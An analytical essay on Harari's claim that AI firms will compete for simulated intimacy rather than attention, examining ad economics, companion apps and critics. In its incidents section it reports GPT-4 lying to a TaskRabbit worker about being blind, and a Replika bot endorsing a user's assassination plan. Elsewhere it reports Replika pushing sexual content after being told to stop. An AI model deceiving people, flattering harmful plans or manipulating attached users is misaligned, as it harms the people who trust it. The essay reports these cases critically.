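# Yuval Noah Harari's "intimacy economy" thesis: will simulated connection replace attention as what companies compete for and sell?

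## How attention is sold, and what selling intimacy would mean

An intimacy economy is a proposed market in which companies mainly compete for, and earn money from, simulated intimacy. A chatbot imitates friendship, love or care, which leads a person to feel close to it and confide in it. The person's trust and disclosures are part of what is sold. The idea's best-known source is Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. Since 2023 he has argued that technology companies, having competed for people's attention, are starting to compete for intimacy with them. Other writers have turned this into a claim about a new kind of economy. In the existing attention economy, companies gather people's limited time and attention and sell it, mostly to advertisers.

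### Why attention is worth money

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, made the basic argument that attention is scarce in a 1971 essay on how organisations should handle information. Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, reprints the core of it. Simon compared information to rabbits, which make lettuce scarce by eating it. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader. Simon suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time. The answer alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

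Simon was thinking about management. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes the example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the minister could read any faster. But if information is plentiful and attention is scarce, it also follows that a business can give information away and sell the attention it attracts.

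Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same 1971 panel, thought of attention as a series of operations: noticing a target, tracking it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. An advertiser who pays for someone to see an ad gets only the beginning of that series. Advertisers want the response, and the ways of pricing online ads differ mainly in how close to it a person must get before the advertiser pays.

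### From an hour online to a payment

Companies that sell attention first attract it with services such as search engines and social networks, which are often free to use. According to the UK government's study of online platforms and digital advertising, British internet users spent over a third of their time online on Google's and Facebook's sites. The companies also collect information about their users. In a note for the OECD's *Competition in Digital Advertising Markets* (2020), British officials described attention and user data as two key inputs to targeted advertising.

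The service then fills some of that time with advertisements. Each showing of an ad to a person is called an impression, or view. According to the UK government's *Appendix M*, newspapers and other publishers sell some of their ad space at a fixed price, directly to advertisers or their agencies. They also compete in real time to sell space through several intermediaries, the appendix says. Facebook and the other large platforms run their own ad sales.

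Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for advertisers, explains how Facebook's ad auction works. Each advertiser names the result it wants and the most it will pay for that result. Meta's software estimates how likely a given person is to produce the result and combines the estimate with the bid to get an "effective bid". In two of Meta's examples, one advertiser wants to spend about $10 per thousand views, or one cent a view, and another wants to spend $10 for each person who installs its app. Suppose, to simplify, that the effective bid is the bid multiplied by the probability. If two in a thousand similar users would install the app, the app maker's effective bid is two cents, and it wins. If only one in two thousand would, its effective bid is half a cent, and the advertiser paying for views wins.

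Advertisers usually quote the price of views by the thousand, as CPM, or cost per mille. With that figure the whole chain reduces to a multiplication:

advertising revenue = users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad

If a hypothetical app showed 40 ads an hour at a CPM (price per thousand ads shown) of $10, someone who used it for an hour a day would bring in 40 cents a day, or $146 a year. Six more minutes a day would add $14.60 a year. Across a billion users, that comes to $14.6 billion a year, enough to justify employing many engineers to get those extra minutes.

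Meta's results follow the same arithmetic. Meta (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026 it delivered 14% more ad impressions than a year earlier, at an average price 12% higher. Multiplied together, these give a rise of about 28%, which matches the growth in the company's total revenue. The number of people using its apps daily rose by only 3%, so most of the extra impressions must have come from showing more ads to each person, whether because people stayed longer or because Meta showed ads more often.

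Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to increase how long or how often people use it. On a social network, software predicts which post or video will keep a particular person watching and shows it next. Engineers test changes on some users and keep the changes that increase use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credited AI-powered recommendations with lifting engagement in the third quarter of 2025, when time spent rose 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta posts $51.24 bn revenue in Q3 with ad price up 10%*. A chatbot's developer can also increase use through the bot's manner and memory, by training it to be the kind of company people come back to.

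### Advertising inside a chatbot

OpenAI has sold advertising in ChatGPT since early 2026, so the businesses of selling attention and selling chatbots now overlap. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a plan to show labelled ads below answers to adults on the free and $8-a-month tiers, and to keep more expensive subscriptions ad-free. OpenAI chooses ads through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, its help page for advertisers. In the standard version of such an auction, software ranks bids after adjusting them for each ad's relevance, and the winner pays only about as much as it needed to beat the runner-up.

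OpenAI first sold ChatGPT ads by the view. The price fell from $60 per thousand views to $25 within ten weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). In May, OpenAI added the option to pay by the click. It reasoned in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that people talking to ChatGPT are often in the middle of a decision, so a click is a meaningful sign that the ad helped. OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. A price of $25 per thousand views is equivalent to $5 per click if one view in two hundred leads to a click. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns were paying for clicks or bidding for outcomes beyond the click, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

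Payment by the click moves risk from the advertiser to the platform. An advertiser that buys views loses its money if nobody responds, but if it buys clicks, the platform has wasted the space. This gives the platform more reason to favor people who are about to act over people who are merely there, though it still needs people to see the ads. OpenAI's advertising principles include the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". This is the company's own description of its intentions, and it is in slight tension with a business in which more conversations mean more places to put an ad.

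### Chatbots as company

A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot that its maker sells mainly as a friend, partner or character. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is sold for many tasks. The distinction is based on how companies sell these products. Some people also use assistants for company, for example by opening one to fix a spreadsheet and staying to talk about a divorce.

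Attachment is a user's emotional bond with a chatbot. People show it when they miss the bot, confide in it or grieve its loss. It resembles a parasocial relationship, the one-sided bond that audiences form with performers who don't know they exist. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described such relationships in 1956, writing about radio and television hosts. A host who chats to the camera as if to a friend can make millions of viewers feel they know the host personally.

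Commercial broadcasters have long made money from such bonds, which is some reason to doubt that selling closeness is new. But a chatbot differs from a television host in ways that could matter commercially. It replies to each person individually, and people tell it things that it can remember a month later. Viewers gave a host their time and perhaps some loyalty, but the host learned almost nothing about any one of them.

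### Three ways to earn from closeness

Definitions of the intimacy economy don't always make clear where the money comes from. Bozdağ (2025), in *The AI-mediated intimacy economy*, defines it as a market system in which people exchange personal and emotional data for experiences that cater to their individual emotional and psychological needs. This definition doesn't specify who pays the company, so a service could fit it while earning all its revenue from ordinary advertising. There are at least three possible sources of revenue, and they have quite different implications for Harari's thesis.

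A company can sell the relationship itself, by subscription or through purchases inside the app. Its income then depends on how many people pay and for how long, so it cares about retention, the share of users who remain after a given time. An extra hour of conversation brings in nothing and uses computing power the company has to pay for. Attachment helps retention because it makes leaving unpleasant. Switching costs also help, because a user who moves to a rival loses things like a chatbot's memory of two years of conversations. It is fairly clear what people are buying from companion apps. It is less clear with assistants, because one monthly fee covers both help with a spreadsheet and conversations about a divorce, and nobody outside the company (perhaps nobody inside it) can say how much of the fee is for each.

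Closeness can also keep people using an app that sells their attention. Someone who returns every evening to talk to a favourite character sees advertisements each time, and the advertisers pay by the thousand views, as they would elsewhere. Intimacy then keeps users coming back, as a well-tuned video feed does for Instagram. In that case, Harari could be right about what companies are building but wrong, or at least premature, about intimacy replacing attention, because companies would still be selling attention.

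The remaining possibility is to charge for influence over what people buy or believe. Simon's father had a rule for resisting persuasion: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." The rule works because the salesman eventually leaves, but a chatbot stays on the user's phone, and a user who has come to think of it as a friend may not think to apply the rule. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, might make the chatbot's advice even more welcome. A seller who believed all this would pay more for a recommendation from the chatbot than for an ad in a box below its answer. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that advertisers will not be satisfied with the labelled box for long and that paid messages could move into the answers themselves. Under OpenAI's principles, ads must not influence answers. The argument is therefore a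 forecast about commercial pressure, and the ads that OpenAI has described so far do not support it.

Influence of this kind is easy to confuse with the intention economy that Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn predict in a 2024 article discussed by Conversable Economist. In that market, companies would sell predictions of, and influence over, what people are about to do. In one of their examples, a chatbot recalls that the user mentioned feeling overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket the two had talked about, with advertisers having bid for the chance. Closeness might make people readier to mention such things, but it isn't necessary. A person planning a renovation will tell ChatGPT the budget, the deadline and the state of the roof without feeling any affection for the chatbot, and all of that is valuable to a builder.

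Influence over opinions raises a separate difficulty because it may not involve a sale. A government or a chatbot's owner could use people's trust to change their political views. That could matter more than everything else in this section and still not appear in a company's revenue.

### What would count as dominance

To replace attention as the dominant commercial currency of the consumer internet, simulated intimacy would have to overtake it as a source of revenue, as what companies design for, and as what advertisers and sellers buy. It could meet one of these tests without meeting the others. For example, engineers might design a companion app to foster attachment, while all the app's income comes from selling attention through ads priced per thousand views. Claims that intimacy is useful to companies, or growing, require much less than the full thesis does.

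The revenue test measures what share of consumer internet revenue comes from simulated intimacy. Passing it would be hard, since advertising made up nearly 98% of Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Subscriptions to companion apps clearly count as intimacy revenue. Subscriptions to assistants count only to the extent that people pay for companionship, and advertising counts as attention revenue unless there is evidence that the user's closeness to a chatbot made the ad worth more. Fast growth from a small base isn't enough to pass, though it may be a reason to expect that intimacy will pass later.

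It is harder to observe what companies tune their products to increase. They could be targeting time spent, attachment, willingness to confide or success at tasks, and one change can raise several of these at once. A better memory, for example, makes an assistant more useful and also makes it feel more like a friend. The measures a company uses to choose between two versions of a product are better evidence of its aims than its public statements of principle or the fact that users become attached, since the company may not have intended that attachment.

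If advertisers paid more to reach people who feel close to a chatbot than to reach similar people who don't, that would be evidence that they are buying intimacy. So would a market in recommendations that the chatbot makes in its own voice. A move from paying for views to paying for clicks and purchases is not enough, because Facebook's advertisers can already bid for app installs without a chatbot friend being involved. The fall in ChatGPT's ad price from $60 to $25 per thousand views is weak evidence against the idea that advertisers will pay a lasting premium just to appear beside a trusted assistant. It covers only ten weeks of a new product and does not separate users who are attached to ChatGPT from those who only wanted information, such as a recipe.

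## What Harari has said since 2023

Harari has said little about revenue or ad prices. He has made his argument in talks, essays and interviews mostly about democracy and language, usually giving the commercial side a sentence or two. His wording has shifted since 2023 in ways that affect what would count as evidence for or against his thesis.

### The first versions, 2023 and 2024

In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk at the Frontiers Forum in April 2023, Harari (2023) said that AI had mastered language, which people use to make laws, money, religions and friendships. AI could therefore change what people believe without having a body or feelings, and he thought intimacy would be its most effective way to do this. He said social media had been a battlefield for attention, and now "the battlefront is shifting from attention to intimacy". He imagined AI systems competing to form relationships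 with people, and warned that they could use those relationships to persuade us to buy particular products or vote for particular politicians.

*The Economist* published an essay by Harari on 28 April 2023. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces passages from it about the next presidential race and cults with machine-written scriptures. These passages match the talk almost word for word, so the essay and the talk can reasonably be treated as one statement.

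The next version appeared in the *New York Times* on 4 September 2024. *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?* (Picciano, 2024) reprints it in full. According to the byline of an abridged copy, *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (Harari, 2024), Harari adapted the essay from *Nexus*, his history of information networks, published that month. He kept the military image ("the battle lines are now shifting from attention to intimacy"), but said more about how social media had won people's attention and added two incidents that he hadn't used in the talk.

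He was also a little more careful in 2024, calling intimacy "a powerful weapon" rather than "the most effective weapon of all" in a political battle, as he had in 2023. He now acknowledged that people differ in how much they want a relationship with an AI and in how easily an AI could manipulate them, though he expected much of the harm to fall on the weakest members of society. He mentioned that AI teachers, doctors and psychotherapists could put the same conversational skills to good use.

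### Children, trust and a definition

In these early versions Harari mostly did not define "intimacy". Then Nikhil Kamath, an Indian entrepreneur and podcast host, asked him at Davos what he meant by it. In the transcript that The Singju Post (2026) dates to 11 February, Harari answered that it was "somebody that you talk with a lot, maybe every day". He said you share your deepest fears, hopes and thoughts with them, and they listen, get to know you, and give "advice that you take very, very seriously".

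Harari's definition doesn't mention love or even liking. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening about a divorce and takes its suggestions to heart meets every part of the definition without thinking of it as a friend. So under this definition, a general-purpose assistant can be an intimate as easily as a companion app can.

The definition also makes one of his claims harder to test. If an intimate is by definition someone whose advice you take very seriously, then saying that intimates change minds adds little. A fair test would need to measure closeness another way, such as by how much a person confides in the chatbot or misses it, and then check whether closer users take more of its advice. The definition is a problem for the idea that intimacy will replace attention too, because talking to someone every day takes time, which companies in the attention economy already gather and sell.

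Harari's other new theme is children. In 2023 he talked mainly about citizens and voters, and in 2024 he added people who are vulnerable to manipulation. In the Kamath interview he said toddlers spend more time with AI than with their family or friends, and tell it things they tell nobody else. He called this "maybe the biggest psychological and social experiment in human history", because nobody knows how someone who learned about friendship from an AI will handle relationships in 15 or 20 years.

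He gave no figures for the toddlers, and the claim about time is hard to believe if AI means chatbots, though easier if it includes the software that picks the next video, which Harari counts as a primitive kind of AI. But a toddler watching videos is part of the existing attention economy. The claim about confiding is more relevant to intimacy, but he gave no evidence for that either.

In a mid-2026 talk, *The next 50 years*, he returned to young people, saying that increasing numbers of them describe chatbots as their closest friends or romantic partners and confide things they keep from parents, siblings and teachers. He also said that when a resource becomes cheap, the bottleneck moves elsewhere, although he was speaking of intelligence and wisdom. An undated Big Think video page, *Yuval Noah Harari*, gives a reason why people might turn to AI: friends and family often can't make room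 for our feelings, partly because they are too preoccupied. If so, one thing people want from a chatbot is attention.

By August 2026, in an interview with *The Economist*'s editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, Harari was talking about trust more generally. In the Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he calls trust the world's most important asset, ahead of oil, money or chips, and says it is moving from people to AI. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Chilean news report, also highlights his prediction that people will stop trusting one another.

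His examples of the move were cryptocurrencies, which he described as essentially money created by AI, and social media feeds. Neither is a very good example. People wrote Bitcoin's rules, and it runs on ordinary software. People who scroll through a feed may simply find it entertaining. But the examples suggest Harari thinks people can trust software without feeling close to it. If so, intimacy would be only one of several ways for a company to gain trust.

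According to *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026), a summary of the interview on the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, Harari also said that Hitler and Stalin could make a whole country listen to the radio but could not be a close friend to each citizen. AI, he said, can be a close friend to millions of people at once, remember details that they have forgotten, and use the relationship for political or commercial ends. This is probably the clearest account of what Harari thinks is new. Closeness used to need a mother, a lover or a friend, who each had time for only a few people.

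Since then he has applied the line about the biggest experiment in history more widely. In October 2026 he used it to describe the race to build superintelligence, in a conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa that appears in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). Intimacy is now one of several things he worries about, along with AI control of finance and whether the law should treat AI systems as persons.

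### The argument in five steps

Harari has not set the argument out formally. Put together from these statements, it goes roughly like this:

1. Social media algorithms won people's attention by provoking fear, hate and greed.
2. Language models can hold a conversation with each person, which those algorithms could not.
3. People can become attached to something that feels nothing for them.
4. A trusted friend changes a person's mind better than almost anyone else can.
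5. So companies, and anyone else who wants to change minds, will compete to form intimate relationships with people through AI.

The first step is mainly about commerce. Harari told Kamath that the companies gave their algorithms one simple goal, to increase engagement, because people who stayed longer saw more ads or left more data to sell. He said the algorithms then experimented on billions of users and found that hate, greed and fear kept them there. As evidence, he pointed out that public debate had broken down in the United States, Brazil and Israel alike, and concluded that the technology they share must be the cause. That conclusion is too quick, because those countries have other things in common, and later in the transcript from The Singju Post Harari himself says that any single-cause explanation of a war is wrong.

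But the commercial part of the first step doesn't depend on what happened to public debate. A company that earns money from time spent has a reason to reward whatever keeps people on its platform. Harari's counterexample supports this. He described a system in Taiwan that promotes posts that appeal to groups with different views, instead of posts that get the most engagement overall. He said it worked very well, but that it was a government experiment and would be a problem for a social media company's business model.

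Steps two and three are about technology and psychology, and they could support a political argument or a commercial one equally well. Step two is plainly true. Step three is not entirely new, since radio and television audiences became attached to hosts who did not know they existed. The headline of *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview by Jiménez Barca (2026) for *El País*, quotes Harari as saying that AI "could be a great manipulative psychopath", which is presumably the same idea of charm without feeling. But he has become less sure that AI lacks feelings. In 2023 he said there was no indication that it had any, and by mid-2026 he was saying that we do not know, because science has no test for them. His argument does not depend on the answer, because it only requires the person to become attached.

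The fourth step is about politics. In the essay that Picciano reprints, Harari introduced it with the words "in a political battle for minds and hearts" and contrasted an intimate friend with mass media. With Kamath, he raised it while discussing new religious sects and AI missionaries. Both times he made a reasonable appeal to common experience but offered no measurements. He also moves from votes to purchases without justifying the step, and it isn't obvious that he can, since we trust a friend's advice about dishwashers partly because the friend doesn't sell them.

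In both the talk and the essay, he mentioned another way bots could change minds. The longer people argue with a bot about abortion or climate change, the more they tell it about themselves, and the better it can fit its arguments to them. This would work even if they disliked the bot, so it is closer to the intention economy than to the intimacy economy.

As a claim about business, the fifth step doesn't follow from the other four. Harari tends not to mention companies at this point. His phrase was "AI fights AI" in 2023 and "algorithm fights algorithm" in 2024, but somebody has to pay for the computers. Companies will keep competing for intimacy only if it earns them more than it costs, and it will replace attention only if it earns more than attention does. He hasn't argued that either is true. The only way he describes to earn money from closeness is to influence what people buy or believe,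 and he doesn't discuss subscriptions.

Even if the first four steps are right, companies could use intimacy to sell more attention. The first step makes this likely, since a company that sells time still has reason to reward whatever keeps people talking. Social media companies had something easy to measure, but Harari hasn't said what number an engineer would try to raise if the aim were intimacy.

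### Lemoine, Chail and the TaskRabbit worker

Most of the evidence in the 2024 essay comes from three incidents. Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer working on LaMDA, an experimental chatbot. In June 2022 he said publicly that it had become sentient, and in July Google fired him. Harari thinks the claim was probably false. He is more interested in Lemoine's willingness to lose a well-paid job for a chatbot's sake, and he asks what else chatbots could get us to do.

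The outline is accurate, though Google said it dismissed Lemoine for breaking its employment and data security policies. It is less clear that the case is about intimacy. In Harari's telling, Lemoine was a devout Christian who thought LaMDA was afraid of being turned off and felt a moral duty to protect it, and people take risks for strangers for the same reason. Nobody was trying to influence Lemoine through LaMDA either, and Google, which owned it, lost an engineer and got some awkward publicity.

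Jaswant Singh Chail's case fits the argument better. On Christmas Day 2021, Chail, then 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, a chatbot girlfriend on the companion app Replika. When he told Sarai about his plans, it replied "That's very wise". When he asked whether it still loved him knowing he was an assassin, it replied "Absolutely, I do".

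Harari says that the assassination was Chail's idea and that Chail apparently had mental difficulties before he encountered the chatbot. In a video he made beforehand, Chail said he wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when troops under British command fired on a crowd in India. This looks like sycophancy, since Sarai agreed with a plan that Chail brought to it. Its agreement may have made him more likely to go through with the plan, though nobody can say how much more. The case is good evidence that a companion app can give an attached user dangerous encouragement, but weaker evidence that it could give people aims they didn't already have. Propagandists mostly need an app that can give people new aims, while advertisers might pay for either effect.

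The TaskRabbit story comes from tests of GPT-4 that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran with OpenAI before the model's release. GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

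The experimenters guided GPT-4 a good deal. Harari's account includes some of this guidance. They gave GPT-4 the task and asked it to reason out loud before it replied to the worker. The Center's write-up adds that GPT-4 had no good way to use web pages by itself, so a researcher carried out its instructions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through that write-up in 2023 and concluded that people had given the model more hints than most retellings suggest. GPT-4 did come up with the excuse, but OpenAI's report on the model also recorded that it was ineffective at the larger task of gathering resources and copying itself without help. Harari writes of GPT-4 manipulating a human to achieve its goal, but the experimenters gave it that goal.

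Those limits belong to a model from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. The incident is also a poor fit because the worker was a stranger doing a small paid job and had no relationship with GPT-4. It is an example of a machine pretending to be human, which Harari wants governments to ban, whereas people who use companion apps generally know they are talking to software.

### The advertising prediction

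None of the three incidents involves a sale. Harari's boldest remark about commerce, from the 2023 talk, was that there was a chance that "within a very short time the entire advertisement industry will collapse". His argument did not depend on intimacy, and he introduced it with the words "Even without creating fake intimacy". He said people would come to use a single AI adviser as a "one-stop oracle" and would no longer need to search the web or read a newspaper. He also said that Google was terrified and that the news and advertising industries should be too.

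Harari's reason was that there is no point in advertising to someone who can just ask the oracle what to buy. Suppose a woman needs a dishwasher. She might see ads on a search page, on a review site and between videos, each paid for by an advertiser hoping to influence her choice. If she instead buys what a chatbot recommends, sellers will eventually realize that those ads are wasted.

But the sellers would still want the chatbot to recommend their dishwashers, and they would offer its owner money. Unless the owner refused, advertising would move to the chatbot, as it has begun to do with the labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers. Harari came close to this point when he added that whoever controls the oracles will become extremely powerful. The prediction also seems inconsistent with his warning, moments earlier, that AI could use relationships to convince us to buy particular products, because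 sellers who paid for that would be advertising.

Harari said only that there was a chance, and he didn't give a date for "a very short time", so the forecast is hard to test exactly, but advertising revenue since 2023 is a fair test of its general idea. He didn't repeat the forecast in the 2024 essay or the Kamath interview. When Kamath asked what a young person who wants to succeed in capitalism should aim for, Harari told him to ask Harari's husband, the businessman in the family.

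### Whose phrase is it?

Harari does not appear to have used the phrase "intimacy economy". It is absent from the 2023 talk, the 2024 essay, the Kamath interview and the mid-2026 talk, and no other statement of his containing it has turned up. He uses a military image, describing a battlefront, battle lines or a front that moves from attention to intimacy. The phrase "intimacy economy" adds the idea of a market, which that image does not imply.

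The earliest dated use of "intimacy economy" that is easy to find is in a blog post of 23 October 2023 by Bertram, a marketing consultant. In the title of *Power of AI in Cultivating Meaningful Connections* (2023), Bertram asked whether the attention economy was becoming "The Intimacy Economy". The phrase is easy to invent, so Bertram may well not have been the first to use it. Bozdağ gave it an academic definition in 2025 and called the change from an attention economy to an intimacy economy a paradigm shift. Project Liberty's newsletter *AI’s shift to the intimacy economy* (2025) covered the subject in October of that year.

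Within weeks of Harari's talk, five Danish professors made a similar argument in an article for the newspaper *Politiken*, dated 23 May 2023. In *Fasten your seatbelt*, Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) predicted a new form of capitalism that they called "intimacy capitalism". They began with Replika, a commercial product whose users, they reported, had a name, "post update blues", for the feeling of having lost a loved one after the company updated its software. They said the tech giants were fighting for intimacy, whereas Harari described AIs fighting each other. Their claim about attention was more modest than the label suggests, because they wrote that the companies were "no longer just fighting for our attention, but also for our intimacy".

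## The case that intimacy is taking attention's place

Søgaard and colleagues, the Danish professors who wrote about "intimacy capitalism" in 2023, built their case on biology. In the 1950s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen described supernormal stimuli, exaggerated versions of a natural signal that get a stronger response from an animal than the real thing. Songbirds give most attention to large, colourful eggs, which in nature are the most likely to hatch into healthy young. If someone puts a larger, brighter egg in the nest, the bird will sit on that one and let its own go cold. The professors also mention an Australian beetle that tries to mate with brown beer bottles until it dies in the sun.

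The professors think companies already do this to people. Pornography exploits sexual desire. Food companies exploit hunger with the "bliss point", the mix of salt, sugar and fat that gives the most pleasure. The psychologist Howard Moskowitz worked it out in the late twentieth century. The professors rank social contact third, after sex and food, and expect chatbots to exploit it in the same way. A companion that is always awake, patient and on your side exaggerates what people seek in social contact.

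As evidence, they cite one study in which people enjoyed talking to a chatbot more, and were less keen to switch to a human, when the chatbot seemed more human. Another suggested that socially anxious people enjoyed such conversations most. This is the right kind of evidence, but reluctance to switch in the middle of a conversation is much weaker than neglecting human relationships for a chatbot.

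People also differ from songbirds in that they can know the egg is fake, but Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that knowing may not help much. They use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. Someone on a glass floor high above a street believes it will hold and is frightened anyway. Similarly, a user can know that a chatbot feels nothing and still be hurt when it responds coldly.

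This helps explain why people would want the product, but not why intimacy would replace attention, since a video feed is arguably a supernormal stimulus too. The professors rely on a story about headphones to explain that shift.

The professors ask whether you would be more affected by a bus stop advert for the "world's best headphones" or by a former colleague who joins you at a café, takes out a new pair and says they are the best she has ever tried. They say Facebook is very good at keeping people on Facebook, but its ads often do little, and it will show you ads for sunglasses just after you have bought some. A chatbot you trusted could influence you more like the colleague than the advert, and it could choose the moment when you would find it hardest to say no.

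The example is persuasive, but it isn't really about intimacy. The professors describe the woman as an acquaintance, and her opinion counts largely because she has used the headphones, which a chatbot can't do. The one figure they give for influence has a similar weakness. It comes from a study led by psychologist David Rand, in which matching political messages to people's age, gender, education and so on increased the messages' effect by 70%. A company can learn those facts about people who feel no closeness to it.

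### The attachment economy

The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit known for criticising the attention economy, thinks an "attachment economy" comes next. In *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), it argues that social media turned people's focus into a commodity and that chatbots are doing the same to their capacity for connection and bonding.

The psychology behind this comes from Zak Stein, who studies psychological harm from AI. By attachment he means the system that evolved to bond infants to their caregivers and that goes on to shape their later relationships. In Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, a write-up of an interview with him, Stein compares the capture of attention to substance abuse and the capture of attachment to a bad relationship. A person can detox from a drug but has to grieve the end of a relationship,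 even if the other party was an AI.

If Stein's comparison is right, a company that has people's attachment should keep its customers longer than one that has only their attention, even if both get the same number of hours. People who give up a video app can find much the same videos elsewhere, while giving up a chatbot partner feels like losing a particular person. The Center mostly leaves this commercial implication unstated, but it does say that humane chatbots, which it wants to be narrow and a bit boring, would be less profitable. So it clearly believes that attachment makes money, though it gives no figures.

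Stein has analysed dozens of cases of people harmed by their relationships with chatbots, reading transcripts and interviewing those involved. These cases can show that the harm is real but not how common it is, because people who came to no harm were unlikely to be among them. This is a problem for Stein because he thinks the larger harm is milder and involves millions of people gradually coming to prefer machines to friends and parents. He also hypothesises that long conversations with something that has no inner life can damage a person's hold on reality, but this is much more speculative, and the economic argument doesn't depend on it.

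One objection is that children have always had teddy bears. Stein answers that a bear never tries to convince a child that it is real, and never changes its personality to keep the child engaged. He adds that a healthy child would choose their mother over the bear. The point about personality matters most for the economics, because a toy company can't change a bear after selling it, whereas a chatbot's developer can keep changing the chatbot for as long as people use it.

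Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers at MIT for decades, offers an explanation for the demand. She began her account to Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, with Tamagotchis and Furbies, electronic toys that children came to love by looking after them. She then turned to social media, which she called "the gateway drug to artificial intimacy" because it got people used to turning to a screen when they felt sad or bored. If she is right, the attention economy helped create demand for the business that may replace it.

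Turkle also thinks that using chatbots could increase the demand for them. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. Friends are busy and sometimes disagree with you, so they compare badly with a chatbot. People who are used to the chatbot may then see less of their friends and want the chatbot more. If so, demand could be expected to grow well beyond the people who are lonely today. But lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more, and interviews alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

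### Selling company to lonely people

James Muldoon, a sociologist who wrote *Love Machines*, focuses more on business models. He and Jul Parke describe an engagement–wellbeing paradox. People turn to a companion app for relief from loneliness, but the company earns money for as long as they keep coming back, so it would lose users if the app cured their loneliness. Muldoon and Parke accept that making something people value can serve both the company and its users up to a point. They think those interests conflict when the company can keep a user only by making the user more dependent.

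They attribute much of the demand to cuts in mental health services and community life, which left a gap for companies to fill. A 2026 New Statesman review of Muldoon's book is harsher, grouping companion apps with social media, dating apps and therapy apps in a "loneliness economy" that sells people back the connection they feel they have lost, often after helping to take it away.

An AI companion app that charges a flat monthly fee profits when users keep subscribing, while extra hours of conversation by themselves only add to the company's costs. Longer use raises profit only if the app shows ads or sells extras during the conversation, or if long conversations make people more likely to renew. The University of Wollongong's *The loneliness economy has put a price on connection* states that "An AI companion profits when you never log off," which isn't quite right for a flat-fee app.

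Many companion apps are free to start with and charge for extras such as romantic content or a richer personality. Muldoon and Parke think this can lead to "emotional upselling loops", in which the company deepens a user's attachment to sell the next feature. Some users received a locked voice message captioned "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time" and had to pay to hear it. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes the general practice as turning "induced desire" into "a revenue stream". In a study of Replika's Google Play reviews, researchers found about 800 reports of the chatbot bringing up sexual content that the user hadn't asked for and continuing when told to stop.

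Reviews can't show how often this happens, since people tend to write them when they are delighted or furious. 800 complaints might also reflect poor tuning as much as deliberate manipulation. But the locked voice message is a direct sale of simulated intimacy, with no advertiser involved.

### From confiding to paying

These writers all rely on roughly the same chain of events, though none sets it out in full. Suppose a man moves to a new city for work and starts telling a chatbot about his evenings.

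Many people confide in chatbots. Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) describes a TikTok video with 2.3 million views in which a girl asks her phone, "What's something you know about me that no one else does?" *Cuddling up to the computer*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found nearly one in ten people in a sample used AI for emotional support or social interaction every week. It is unclear whether people tell a chatbot more than they would tell a search engine. They have typed their symptoms and worries into search engines for decades without growing fond of the search engines.

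The app stores what the man says and begins to tailor its replies to him, for example by asking about the difficult manager he mentioned in March. Muldoon and Parke say that this accumulated knowledge builds familiarity and a sense of interdependence. Researchers could test that by giving everyone in a trial the same chatbot, with memory switched on for a randomly chosen half, and comparing how close the two groups feel to it and how often they return. They would have to allow for memory also making a chatbot better at ordinary tasks.

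The user comes to trust the chatbot. Surveys of long-standing users are a poor guide to whether this happens, because people who distrusted the chatbot will mostly have stopped using it. Researchers would need to follow the same people from their first week and find out why any trust grew. A man who trusts a chatbot because its advice keeps turning out well is treating it as a good reference book. His trust counts as a product of intimacy only if it also comes from something more, such as warmth or flattery.

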